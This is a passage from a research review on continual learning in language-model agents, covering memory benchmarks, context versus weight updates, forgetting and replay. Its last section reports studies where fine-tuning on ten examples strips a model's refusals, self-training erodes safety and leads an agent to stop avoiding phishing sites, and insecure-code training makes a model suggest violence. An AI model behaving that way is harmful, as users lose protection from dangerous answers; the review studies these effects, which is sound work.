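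Two of the researchers reviewed each task, followed by two or three experts in the field. The experts judged whether the work was realistic, whether knowledge from early steps would help later, and whether the improvement would be large enough to measure. They spent an average of 2.14 hours on each round of review. They assessed task descriptions, and the study reports no human scores on the tasks, so we don't know how much a person would have learned from the same streams.

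The simplest way to use experience is to keep the entire history in the prompt, labeled full context in the table below. The other systems are more selective. With a *notepad*, the model writes and revises its own notes. Mem0 extracts short memories after each step and fetches the ten most relevant for the next. ACE keeps a playbook of lessons and updates it after every task. Claude Code keeps one long conversation and shortens it when it grows too large.

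| System | Model | Normalised reward | Normalised gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30 |
| Full context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $39 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18 |
| Full context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2% | 19.5% | $50 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14 |
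| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2% | 9.4% | $13 |
| Full context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6% | 6.2% | $15 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. With GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, full context did beat the notepad, and with GPT-5.4 it also beat ACE. But with Gemini 3.1 Pro the notepad did better on both measures. Mem0, which they tested only with GPT-5.4, had the same gain as full context at the same cost and fell behind only in reward. The totals for each task allow a closer comparison:

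| Normalised gain by task | Sonnet 4.6, full context | GPT-5.4, full context | GPT-5.4, Mem0 | GPT-5.4, ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio band | 24% | 38% | 20% | 0% |
| Python bugs | 23% | 7% | 27% | 18% |
| Disease survival | 7% | −2% | −3% | 13% |
| Database | 25% | 24% | 36% | 7% |
| Poker | 3% | −4% | −2% | 0% |
| Furniture sales | 71% | 57% | 42% | 13% |
| Average | 25.4% | 20.1% | 20.2% | 8.6% |

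Mem0 did better than full context on tasks where a single stored fact, such as the meaning of a column or the location of a file, can save the agent a search. It did worse on the radio band and the sales forecasts, where the agent has to combine many observations. This explanation is a guess based on six tasks, but the pattern is a reason to choose a memory system for a particular job rather than by its average. The average can also depend heavily on one kind of task, since almost half of the leading system's total gain comes from the sales forecasts.

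The error margins understate the uncertainty in the gains. Asawa and colleagues ran nearly every system five times with its experience but only once without it, and the margins leave out chance variation in that one run. On the Python bugs, GPT-5.4 without memory scored from 8.1 to 10.0 points out of 19, depending on which memory system's software it was running in. Both the software and chance may have contributed to that spread.

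The streams are also short, which favours full context. The retailer's assistant would soon have too much history for one prompt.

### When the database changes halfway

After question 20, Asawa and colleagues restructure the database. They rename one table, delete some of its rows and add a replacement. They split one product group's review dates into year and month columns and blank out 30% of the old dates. For electronics, they add a column of updated prices but keep the old price column.

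An agent that asks for the renamed table by its old name gets an error, so it has a reason to look again. If it uses the old price column, the query still runs and returns an outdated price. The retailer's assistant could make a similar mistake if its notes included last year's refund window, and there would be no sign of it until a customer complained.

Asawa and colleagues report that agents commonly kept early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback that their answers were wrong. They don't say how often this happened. Their results tables also give a single score for all 40 questions, which can hide what happens after the change. Suppose the retailer's assistant, without memory, answers 70% of refund questions correctly both before and after a new policy. With memory, it answers 90% correctly before the change and 60% after it. If the two periods are equally long, its average with memory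 is 75%, which is five points higher than without memory, even though memory lowers its accuracy by ten points after the change.

The examples they print show agents making different mistakes. In the sales task, one agent received an overall score of 0.945 and decided that it had forecast too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York. It changed its five-year forecast to about 228 a year. When the next score was 0.936, the agent decided that this forecast was too low and replaced it with one that rose from 321 to 580. The underlying growth rates never changed in this task. The agent had reacted to a tiny difference in a score that covered 75 forecasts.

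Another agent failed to use what it had already seen. In its fifteenth dataset on the fictional disease, 28 of the 36 groups of patients depended on traits that the dataset didn't record. Earlier datasets had recorded some of these traits, and the agent had a notepad, but it decided that the 28 groups belonged to a different study and gave them all the same survival estimates.

Difficulty judging whether a surprising result is noise or a real change can lead a system both to cling to old beliefs and to overreact to new results. The same problem arises in learning theory when deciding how much past data to use. A system that simply trusted recent experience more would do better with the restructured database and worse with the bed frames.

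In poker, the best way to play a hand depends on the opponent, so experience with one opponent can mislead an agent about the next. Five of the 12 systems won less with experience than without it. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the largest drop, winning 115 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over the 120 hands, compared with 317 when it started each hand afresh. Notes about an earlier opponent may have caused the drop, but the study doesn't test this.

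To see whether knowledge survives such changes, Asawa and colleagues separate the gain on the first task after each change (stability) from the gain on the tasks that follow (plasticity). Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad kept the most across changes but adapted less well afterwards, and GPT-5.4 with full context kept almost nothing. These results rest on few tasks. The database stream has only two such "first" questions, and one of them is the first question of the whole stream, when the agent has no experience.

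A simpler test would add a third run in which the agent's memory is cleared at the change. If this agent then does better than the one that kept its memory, the old experience hurt performance more than it helped.

### Context, weights or both

None of the systems in Continual Learning Bench changed the model's weights. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two channels on the same streams of tasks. The experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, and 109 tasks from four environments: 22 bugs in one Python library, 21 jobs with simulated file and payment apps, 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory, and 44 faulty queries to one financial database.

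For each task, the agent first made 16 separate attempts, which determined its score. It then learned from them and made at least 16 more attempts at the same task, which gave it further experience but didn't affect its score. Mirtaheri and colleagues repeated this with five random task orders in each environment.

In the context channel, the system put records of past attempts and their results into the prompt. The best rule kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding more once they filled about 76,000 tokens. The weights channel used two kinds of training. *Reinforcement learning* compares attempts at a task and makes the choices in the better ones more likely. *Self-distillation* shows a copy of the model a successful attempt, or the feedback on a failed one, and trains the model to imitate that better-informed copy.

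| Success rate | Python bugs | Apps | Laboratory | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| Self-distillation only | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Past attempts in context | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Past attempts and reinforcement learning | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

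Putting past attempts in context helped far more than training, except on the database, where the two were about equal. The benefit of combining them is less certain. The combination in the last row beat context alone in four of the five sets of task orders, by 0.4 to 6.7 points, and did slightly worse in the fifth. With so few runs, chance could produce an average difference of 2.2 points. Mirtaheri and colleagues also chose the best of 14 methods after seeing the results, which tends to exaggerate the chosen method's advantage. The evidence for combining them is stronger under a different rule, which also kept failed attempts. There, reinforcement learning raised the average from 43.5% to 49.8% and helped in all 20 combinations of environment and task order.

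The training used at least 32 automatically graded attempts at every task, an advantage that a deployed assistant would usually lack. A customer asks the retailer's assistant for a refund once, and nobody may ever tell the assistant whether its answer was right. Patel raised the same objection to training on tasks that many copies of a model can repeat.

### Why past attempts led agents to skip checks

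The agent worked faster with past attempts in its prompt. In the app environment, it almost stopped reading the documentation because the earlier attempts showed how to use the apps. This is sensible as long as the apps don't change.

But the agent also dropped steps it needed for the current task. On the database, it increasingly submitted a corrected query without running any query first. It solved more tasks but also submitted more wrong answers. Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that the agent extended a useful shortcut too far. A past attempt can show which table holds the loans, but not whether today's query returns the right total.

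One task asked the agent to split a $119 electricity bill equally among four people, including the person who had paid. With only past attempts in context, the agent in one run requested $31.25 from each of the other three instead of the correct $29.75, and finished without checking. When it had also been trained with reinforcement learning, it requested the correct amount and read the requests back before finishing. All 16 attempts at this task succeeded after the training, compared with ten without it, and the agent inspected the result in 44% of attempts, up from 6%.

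Reinforcement learning could restore checks because it compares attempts at the same task. When attempts that include a check succeed more often, training makes checking more likely, even if the past attempts in the prompt lack checks. In the database stream, the share of attempts that ran a query fell at first and then recovered towards its original level. The agent still made few unnecessary lookups in the other environments. Self-distillation didn't restore the checks consistently, perhaps because the copy that the agent imitates is already given the answer or feedback and can skip steps too.

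Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the checks caused the extra successes, and some of their examples give reason to doubt it. On the last database task in one run, the agent trained with reinforcement learning always ran a query first and succeeded in two of 16 attempts. The agent trained with self-distillation never ran one but succeeded in six. To settle the question, an experimenter would have to force some agents to check and prevent others from checking.

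The checks may matter more in deployment than in this experiment, because each environment stayed the same throughout and the tasks came in random order. The study therefore measures learning rather than adaptation to a shift. An agent that has stopped reading the documentation loses nothing while it stays the same, but won't notice when a new version changes a function. The rule that did best here would also be a poor choice in a changing environment, because it stops adding past attempts once its space is full and would keep showing the agent attempts from before the change. A rule that dropped the oldest successes to make room for new ones scored only slightly lower, at 47.9%.

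### Longer assignments and written skills

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests newer models on longer professional work. More than 50 specialists wrote its 120 tasks, each a series of five assignments. In one task, an engineer's assistant compares two versions of a chip design, diagnoses a bug, adapts the fix, checks the chip's security and documents the faults for customers. The agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next, and it keeps its notes and skills between tasks.

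The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed 23.3% of the ladders when it could revise each failed submission once after some feedback. With a single submission per level, it passed 42.2% of the levels and completed 20% of the ladders.

These figures are weaker evidence about learning than they seem. A failure ends the ladder, so the pass rates would fall from level to level even for an agent that learned nothing and was equally good at every level. The last column of this table shows the pass rates for such an agent, one that has a 75% chance of passing any level it reaches.

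| Level | Opus 5, share of all ladders | Opus 5, share of those that reached the level | Invented agent, share of all ladders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 86% | 75% |
| 2 | 57% | 66% | 56% |
| 3 | 39% | 69% | 42% |
| 4 | 33% | 85% | 32% |
| 5 | 23% | 70% | 24% |
| Average of all levels | 47.7% | | 45.8% |

The invented agent ends up with nearly the same scores as Opus 5. Opus 5 may still have learned something. Later levels have more requirements, so experience may have offset the added difficulty, and the ladders that Opus 5 climbed furthest were probably those that suited it best. *Continual Learning Exam* says that measuring how much knowledge from earlier tasks contributes would require a comparison with a system whose memory is reset before each task. The improvement with feedback doesn't measure learning between tasks either, since a second chance at the same assignment would help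 most agents.

The grading is also strict. A level has about 27 requirements on average, and an agent fails the level if it misses any of them. An agent that met each requirement 99% of the time, independently, would pass only about 76% of levels with 27 requirements.

In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared agents that keep their experience with agents that start fresh. The five streams of 100 tasks cover law, finance, healthcare, office work and mathematics, and run roughly from easy to hard. After each task, the agent sees feedback and can write or revise a *skill*, a set of reusable instructions. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7. Keeping experience raised the average score in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and field, by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1.

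To find out how much the written skills contributed, they tested two of the models in three of the fields with the same history and feedback but no way to write skills. The average score was 0.469 without experience, 0.585 with history and feedback, and 0.582 when the models could also write skills. These averages cover only tasks on which each version gave a valid answer. Skills tended to help when an answer had to match exactly or follow a fixed procedure, and to hurt on open-ended questions. GPT-4o wrote more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often, because many were too specific to the task that led to them.

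Some of the improvement may come from learning how answers are graded. In healthcare, GPT-5.3-Codex's score on questions that required an exact match rose from 0.321 to 0.857. Feedback can teach a model to format its answers correctly without teaching it any medicine. This is useful to a company whose software needs that format, but it is much less than learning a profession.

### Which tests make old experience wrong

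In the three studies that compare the same agent with and without its past work, keeping that work usually helps. Having the history in context achieves about 25% of the possible improvement for the best system of Asawa and colleagues, 29% for that of Mirtaheri and colleagues, and 22% on average across Guan and colleagues' three fields. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the tasks, models and scales all differ. Organised memory had no consistent advantage over plain history in either of the two studies that compared them.

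They differ in whether an agent ever has to discard what it has learned.

| Study | Compares the system with a fresh start | Changes that make old experience wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asawa and colleagues | Yes | The restructured database and new poker opponents |
| Mirtaheri and colleagues | Yes | None within a stream |
| *Continual Learning Exam* | No | New goals and constraints, but mostly designed for reuse |
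| Guan and colleagues | Yes | None planned |

Even in Continual Learning Bench, most of the apparent change does not alter the underlying facts. For example, the full set of transmitters that the agent has to map is fixed from the start and only becomes easier to see. Asawa and colleagues call this drift "epistemic rather than real". An agent that never discards information can do well on such a task, but it would fail if the transmitters moved.

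In a small additional experiment, Mirtaheri and colleagues moved finished agents, with their memories, into environments they had not worked in. Memories from each of the other three environments raised success on the Python bugs and lowered it in the apps. The result is tentative because there was only one agent for each combination of starting environment and memory rule, but it does show that irrelevant experience can do harm even when it is accurate. The retailer should therefore test its assistant with and without memory whenever it launches a new product line or changes a policy, rather than rely on a gain it measured before the change.

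## Experiments that update the weights

Notes and past attempts help an agent only while the system keeps retrieving them. Further training stores the lesson in the model's weights, so it takes up no room in the prompt, but it may damage the model's other abilities. In the agent streams, training on past attempts mostly helped less than putting them in the prompt. Other researchers also tested abilities that the new training did not cover, so they can compare what the model gained with what it forgot.

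### Eleven years of monthly updates

In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) asked whether developers can keep a model current by continuing its training instead of starting again. They divided Common Crawl into 114 monthly snapshots, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then on a fixed amount of text for each of the next 113 months, about 3 billion tokens a month in the longer runs.

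The outcome depended mainly on the amount of replay and the *learning rate*, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. One replay rule gives every month so far an equal share of the training text, so by the hundredth month only 1% of the text is new. Another always gives half to the new month and divides the rest among the earlier ones. Developers normally start the learning rate high and lower it until training ends, which doesn't work if training continues indefinitely. The simplest solution is to raise it to the same peak every month. Li and colleagues also tried a peak that shrinks over the years, so that later updates change the model less.

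For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, about one every two years, and always used the latest. The table gives average perplexity (lower is better) relative to a reference model trained once on text from all the months. The percentages are converted from the logarithms in the paper.

| Method | Newest month | Earlier months | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly updates, no replay | −1.1% | +8.5% | +15.6% |
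| No replay, shrinking peak | −0.2% | +6.0% | +16.0% |
| Half replay | +0.7% | +0.7% | +16.3% |
| Half replay, shrinking peak | +1.6% | −0.2% | +16.6% |
| Equal share for every month | +4.5% | +0.1% | +17.8% |
| New model every two years | +3.8% | −0.3% | +17.7% |

Without replay, the model learned the newest month best and forgot the most. Half replay removed nearly all of the forgetting at a small cost in new learning. A penalty on changing important weights did much less, leaving earlier months 5.7% worse than the reference. Every method did far worse on months that the model had not reached yet, so a developer who never updates a model for fear of forgetting probably loses more than one who updates it carelessly. (Part of that last column reflects the shorter training of the early versions.)

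Continual training with half replay and a shrinking peak learning rate roughly matched the series of models trained from scratch on old text and beat it on new text, with 62% less training. The saving applies only if a developer needs a current model throughout the eleven years. A developer who needed one only in July 2024 could train it from scratch with half as many tokens as the continual run. That model scored 50.6 on a set of 22 general tasks, and the best continually trained model scored 50.1.

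Replay also helped some subjects and hurt others. On documentation for NumPy, an older library, half replay cut the extra perplexity on the newest version from about 7% to 4%. On documentation for PyTorch, released in 2016, equal shares raised the extra perplexity from roughly zero to 13%, because much of the replayed text was older than the library. Learning theory predicts this conflict when subjects drift at different speeds. Facts in Wikipedia needed less replay, and the model often knew a month's facts best after training on web text from several years later. New web pages repeat old facts, so training on them already provides some replay.

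These are the most realistic changes in any of the experiments on updating weights, but the models are small and were not trained as assistants. Except on the general tasks, the scores measure how well a model predicts text rather than how often it answers correctly.

### How far the answers move

Companies usually adapt a finished assistant by fine-tuning it on a particular job. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate answers somebody else wrote, with reinforcement learning, which trains it on answers it generates itself. They used both methods to teach Qwen2.5-3B mathematics, chemistry and software tool use, and trained dozens of models with different settings. They then tested these models on six abilities the original model already had, including common sense, following instructions and programming.

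Models trained with reinforcement learning kept their old abilities almost intact, while models trained by imitation to the same score on the new task forgot substantially more. The forgetting from imitation was worst in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss in other abilities.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal think the method matters less than how far it moves the model's answers on the new task. They measure this with the *KL divergence*,

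$$D = \sum_y P_{\text{old}}(y)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{old}}(y)}{P_{\text{new}}(y)},$$

where $y$ runs over the possible answers to a prompt and $P$ is the probability that the old or new model gives each one. $D$ is zero if nothing has changed, and it is large if the new model hardly ever gives answers that the old one often gave.

Suppose a customer asks the retailer's assistant to take back a three-week-old purchase, which the shop doesn't allow. Two possible replies are correct, one plain and one formal, and a third is wrong.

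| Model | Plain refusal | Formal refusal | Accepts the return | $D$ from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0 |
| After rewarding its own correct replies | 85% | 14% | 1% | 0.78 |
| After imitating formal replies | 1% | 98% | 1% | 3.25 |

Both trained versions are right 99% of the time. With reinforcement learning, the model mostly samples plain refusals, because it already favours them, and the reward makes both kinds of refusal more likely in proportion. Imitation also replaces the plain refusal, which needed no correction. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal prove, for a simplified case, that reinforcement learning ends at the always-correct model closest to the original. (Their proof measures the divergence with the old and new models swapped.)

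They tested the idea on a tiny network that had learned to recognise clothes and handwritten digits. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as an answer for an even one, and measured how much it forgot about clothes. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the change in the weights explained between 34% and 58%, depending on how they measured it. Training the network to imitate the correct labels closest to its existing answers caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is good evidence that the choice of answers matters more than the algorithm.

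Another experiment, on the chemistry questions, tested whether reinforcement learning preserves old abilities because it trains on the model's own answers or because it makes wrong answers less likely. Training only on the model's own correct answers preserved old abilities about as well as the full method. Training on right and wrong answers from elsewhere caused about as much forgetting as imitation. So the protection comes from using the model's own answers.

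In the language models, the KL divergence explained only 71% of the variation. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal attribute the weaker fit to measurement noise. They say they don't know why a larger divergence does more damage or whether the rule holds for the largest models.

If the rule also holds for concept shift, reversing an old answer risks more forgetting than improving a skill the model partly has, but the experiments covered only new skills. Just after the refund window changes, for example, the assistant might still accept the return 95% of the time. Reducing that to 1% would require a divergence of about 4.2, even if training kept the balance between plain and formal refusals. The model would also rarely produce a refusal that training could reward.

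### A model that learns from its better-informed self

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and the retailer may have only examples of good replies by its staff. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used self-distillation, which also appeared in the agent streams, to train a model on such examples without making it imitate them word for word. The method uses two copies of the model. The teacher has the customer's message and the staff member's reply in its prompt, while the student has only the message. The student writes an answer. At each token, the method compares the two copies' probabilities for the next token and adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

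This works if the teacher performs well and still writes much like the original model. On a tool-use test, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right call 42% of the time without an example in its prompt and 100% of the time with one. The model with the example, which serves as the teacher, diverged from the original by 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by imitation.

Self-distillation then beat imitation on chemistry, software tools and medicine, and preserved older abilities better. After the chemistry training, the average score on six older tests fell by 12.1 points with imitation and by one point with self-distillation. The loss was larger on following instructions, where the score fell from 74.3 to 35.3 with imitation and to 66.8 with self-distillation. Self-distillation's 7.5-point loss there would matter more than the average to a shop that gives its assistant a long list of rules.

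Imitation can make a model worse at the task it is training on. The medical examples contained answers but no reasoning. After imitating them, Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model from 2025, wrote 29% shorter responses, and its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7%.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues also taught the model about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after its knowledge cutoff, using Wikipedia articles and questions about them.

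| Method | Every detail correct | Correct on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles alone | 9% | 7% |
| Imitating answers to questions | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in the prompt, no training | 91% | 100% |

Retrieval was therefore still slightly better, at least when it always found the right article, and it didn't require changing the weights. For facts that can be looked up, training is worthwhile mainly if the search is poor or the added text costs too much.

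Self-distillation takes about four times as long as imitation, and it depends on how well the model learns from its prompt. On the chemistry questions, it scored lower than imitation with a 3-billion-weight model, but four points higher with a 7-billion-weight model and seven points higher with a 14-billion-weight model. This trend is encouraging for larger models, but all three models belong to one older family, and the method needed good examples. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues leave learning from ordinary user conversations to future work, although deployed assistants have more of these than any other material.

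### Changing a few hundred slots

The fine-tuning methods above can change any weight in the model. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, confine new facts to a small part of it. They replaced one layer of a model with 1.3 billion weights by a table of a million memory slots. For each token, the model looks up a few dozen slots at a time and combines their contents. To add a fact, they update only slots that the model uses often for that fact and seldom for general text. The score for slot $i$ is

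$$\text{share of lookups for the new text} \times \ln\frac{N+1}{n_i+1},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of batches of general text, out of $N$, in which the model used the slot. With $N = 1{,}000$, a slot that accounts for 2% of the lookups and appears in nine general batches scores 0.092. A slot that accounts for 5% but appears in every batch scores zero, so the method leaves it alone. It probably holds something like grammar.

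The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, with sparse memory updating up to 500 slots at each step. Ordinary fine-tuning learned the facts about as well, but the model's score on a different set of factual questions fell by 89%. The score fell by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, and by 11% with sparse memory. These percentages are relative to a low starting score, which for the ordinary version was only about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, judging by training runs that barely changed the model.

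The original method requires a model built with such a memory, which few companies have. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds the slots to models that have already finished pre-training and again reports fast learning with little forgetting, while full fine-tuning badly damaged mathematical reasoning. Both studies mostly teach models facts. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval is the natural way to supply facts today. They say their real goal is for models to learn skills that are hard to look up, such as better programming.

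Neither Lin et al. nor Shenfeld, Damani et al. compared their method with replay. Replay was the most effective remedy in the monthly updates, so it isn't clear how much the newer methods add for a company that still has suitable old data.

### Whether lost abilities come back

*Evolution strategies* train a model by making copies with small random changes to the weights, testing every copy on the new task, and moving the model's weights in the directions that scored well. This uses less memory than ordinary training, which makes it attractive for updating models in use.

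In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with an evolutionary strategy that used 30 copies of the model. The task was Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. They also tracked the model's score on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible ending to a description. The model had learned the puzzle after about 200 rounds, but its HellaSwag score kept falling, to about 10% below its peak. Reinforcement learning reached a similar puzzle score without this decline.

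*LLM Fine-Tuning Doesn't Have to Mean Forgetting* (2026), from Cognizant, whose laboratory had promoted the method, reports a different result. The model's HellaSwag score fell by 8 points over the first 300 rounds of Countdown training, then returned almost to where it started. The researchers conclude that most of this forgetting is temporary drift, not permanent damage.

The company's own averages weaken that conclusion. The older abilities dropped by around 5 points on average with 30 copies, and the drop nearly disappeared with 256. The company also developed a remedy that pulls the weights back towards their original values after each step, which brought the average drop close to zero with only 30 copies. It would not have needed this remedy if lost abilities reliably came back by themselves. It attributes the forgetting to random changes that don't affect the new task and accumulate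 from round to round, which gives no reason to expect a recovery. The two groups' final HellaSwag scores may differ by chance, since the method is noisy with so few copies. Repeating both runs many times with the same settings would help to settle this.

Whether a loss is "permanent" also depends on whether a later repair counts as recovery. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tried to repair a model that had been trained by imitation, using general prompts and the original model as its teacher. After the chemistry training, this repair raised the average on the older tests from 53.4 to 60.2, recovering about half of the fall from the original 65.5. But the teacher may have supplied the lost ability again, so the result doesn't show that the ability had survived in the weights. For a company that trains offline and tests before release, only the final score matters, but a temporary 8-point fall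 would matter if the model served customers while it was learning.

The dispute also tests the KL rule. Abdi and colleagues blame forgetting on large changes to nearly all the weights, whereas reinforcement learning left about 95% of them practically unchanged. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal had found that changes can look this sparse because the number format rounds tiny changes to zero. With a more precise format, nearly all the weights changed and performance stayed the same. Cognizant agrees that the size of the change isn't the cause, because the change remained large after the remedy had removed the forgetting.

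But Cognizant's Countdown results don't fit the KL rule either. Reinforcement learning moved the model's answers on the new task much further than evolution strategies did, yet it caused less forgetting on average. The difference in forgetting matched how far each method moved the answers on old tasks. The KL rule may hold only among methods that learn from individual answers, so a company should still retest old abilities directly.

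### Google's sleep phase

Google Research's *The sleep framework* (October 2026) describes a method that combines several of these ideas. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) links a model's temporary context and its fixed weights through a chain of blocks that update at different speeds. Fast blocks take in recent material, and slow blocks hold older knowledge. A fast block eventually overwrites what it holds, so the model must first copy anything worth keeping to a slower block.

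It does this during "sleep", when it takes in little or no new input. In the first phase, the model switches off some weights in a faster block and switches on unused ones in a slower block. The smaller version of the model, from before the new weights became active, then teaches the larger one. As in self-distillation, the student learns partly from its own answers. It also trains by continuing text that the teacher wrote, with a reward for staying close to the original. The new weights add capacity for learning, while the old weights in the slower block stay stable.

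In the second phase, "dreaming", the model writes its own practice material. It uses reinforcement learning, without human supervision, to rehearse what it has recently learned and connect it with older knowledge. This resembles replay, except that the model generates the old material, so a company doesn't have to store it.

Behrouz and colleagues report that their experiments on new facts, few-shot learning, long texts and continual learning support both the sleep phase and the added weights. Before deployment, the method would need to be tested to find out how many nights it keeps working. The protection relies partly on new weights, so a model that ran the sleep phase every night for years would need many of them or a good rule for reusing old ones. The model could also reinforce its own mistakes by training on practice material it wrote.

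### Losing the ability to learn

Over a long series of updates, a model can become less able to learn anything new, even if it forgets nothing. This decline is called *loss of plasticity*. Dohare and colleagues showed it in *Nature* in 2024, with networks much smaller than today's language models. After long sequences of image-recognition tasks, standard networks learned new tasks no better than a very simple network would. Repeatedly resetting a small share of the least-used units to random weights kept the networks able to learn.

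Nobody has shown that current language models suffer the same decline once deployed. The closest evidence comes from the monthly updates, where the model without replay was on average about 1% better on its newest month than the reference, so 113 updates didn't stop it from learning. But an average over all the months could hide a decline in the last ones, and the model had also trained on more text in total than the reference. A direct test would give the hundredth update to both the updated model and a copy from years earlier, and compare how much each learned.

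Some remedies for forgetting, such as the shrinking learning-rate peak, work by reducing plasticity. A company that tunes its updates only to protect scores on old tasks could produce a model that hardly adapts.

### How close the experiments come to deployment

| Study and method | Model | New material | New-task result | Retained abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, half replay and shrinking peak | 3 billion weights | 113 months of web text | Perplexity 1.6% above the reference | Older text 0.2% below the reference |
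| Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, imitation | Qwen2.5-3B | One task at a time | Similar to reinforcement learning | Substantial loss |
| Same study, reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-3B | One task at a time | Similar to imitation | Nearly unchanged |
| Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, imitation | Qwen2.5-7B | Chemistry | 32.1% to 66.2% | 65.5 to 53.4 |
| Same study, self-distillation | Qwen2.5-7B | Chemistry | 32.1% to 70.2% | 65.5 to 64.5 |
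| Lin and colleagues, full fine-tuning | 1.3 billion weights | 1,000 facts | Score above 0.7 out of 1 | Down 89% |
| Same study, sparse memory | 1.3 billion weights | 1,000 facts | Score above 0.7 out of 1 | Down 11% |
| Abdi and colleagues, evolution strategies | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 53.0% | HellaSwag about 10% below its peak |
| Same study, reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 56.4% | Stable |
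| Cognizant, evolution strategies with 30 copies | Qwen and Llama, 1.5 to 7 billion | One task at a time | Much the same with and without the remedy | Down about 5 points; near zero with the remedy |

Only the experiments with monthly updates last long enough, and involve realistic enough changes, to provide much evidence about years of deployment, and nobody uses their models as assistants. Most of the fine-tuning results come from a single new task. The longest series of skills, by Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, has three. Self-distillation preserved the earlier skills in that series while imitation lost them, but an assistant updated monthly would go through more than three updates in its first year. A loss of one point per update would be easy to miss in a single test, but if the losses accumulated, they would reach 12 points after a year.

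The fine-tuning experiments also add knowledge without making any old answer wrong. Their tests count every lost answer as forgetting, which is correct for common sense or grammar. But when a retailer changes its refund window, its assistant has to stop giving the old answer and keep related ones, such as the rule for faulty goods. After every update, the retailer would need to test the assistant on two sets of old questions, one whose answers still hold and one whose answers have changed, because a method that preserved every old answer would fail on the second set.

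## Experiments and incidents in which adaptation does harm

An update can make an assistant more harmful without erasing any of its old skills, and a test for forgotten skills would not detect the harm. The retailer's assistant might start helping a fraudster it used to turn away, or pay out refunds because customers who get money leave good ratings.

### Refusals that wear off

Near the end of a model's training, developers teach it to refuse dangerous requests, and later training can undo this. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) got GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow nearly any harmful instruction by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. They also found that fine-tuning on popular collections of harmless instructions and answers reduced safety, though to a lesser extent. They suggested that the model may forget its refusal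 training as it forgets other things, or that training it to be helpful may directly weaken its tendency to refuse.

Those models are obsolete, but the effect has persisted in later ones. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models that produce their own training material. In one method, a model invents programming problems and learns by solving them. The material contained nothing explicitly harmful, yet models with 7 and 14 billion weights gave fewer safe answers afterwards. The team repeated the training, testing the model every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually. An agent that had trained itself to operate a computer also stopped avoiding phishing websites.

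Developers can try to teach the refusals again after each update. Shao and colleagues gave one of these models a short round of safety training, which raised its share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the original level. A longer round might do better, but developers would still need to test whether the old refusals had returned.

### A narrow lesson that spreads

Narrow training can also make a model volunteer harmful ideas when no one has made a harmful request. Betley and colleagues found this effect in 2025 and called it *emergent misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick money. A version trained on secure code did not give such answers.

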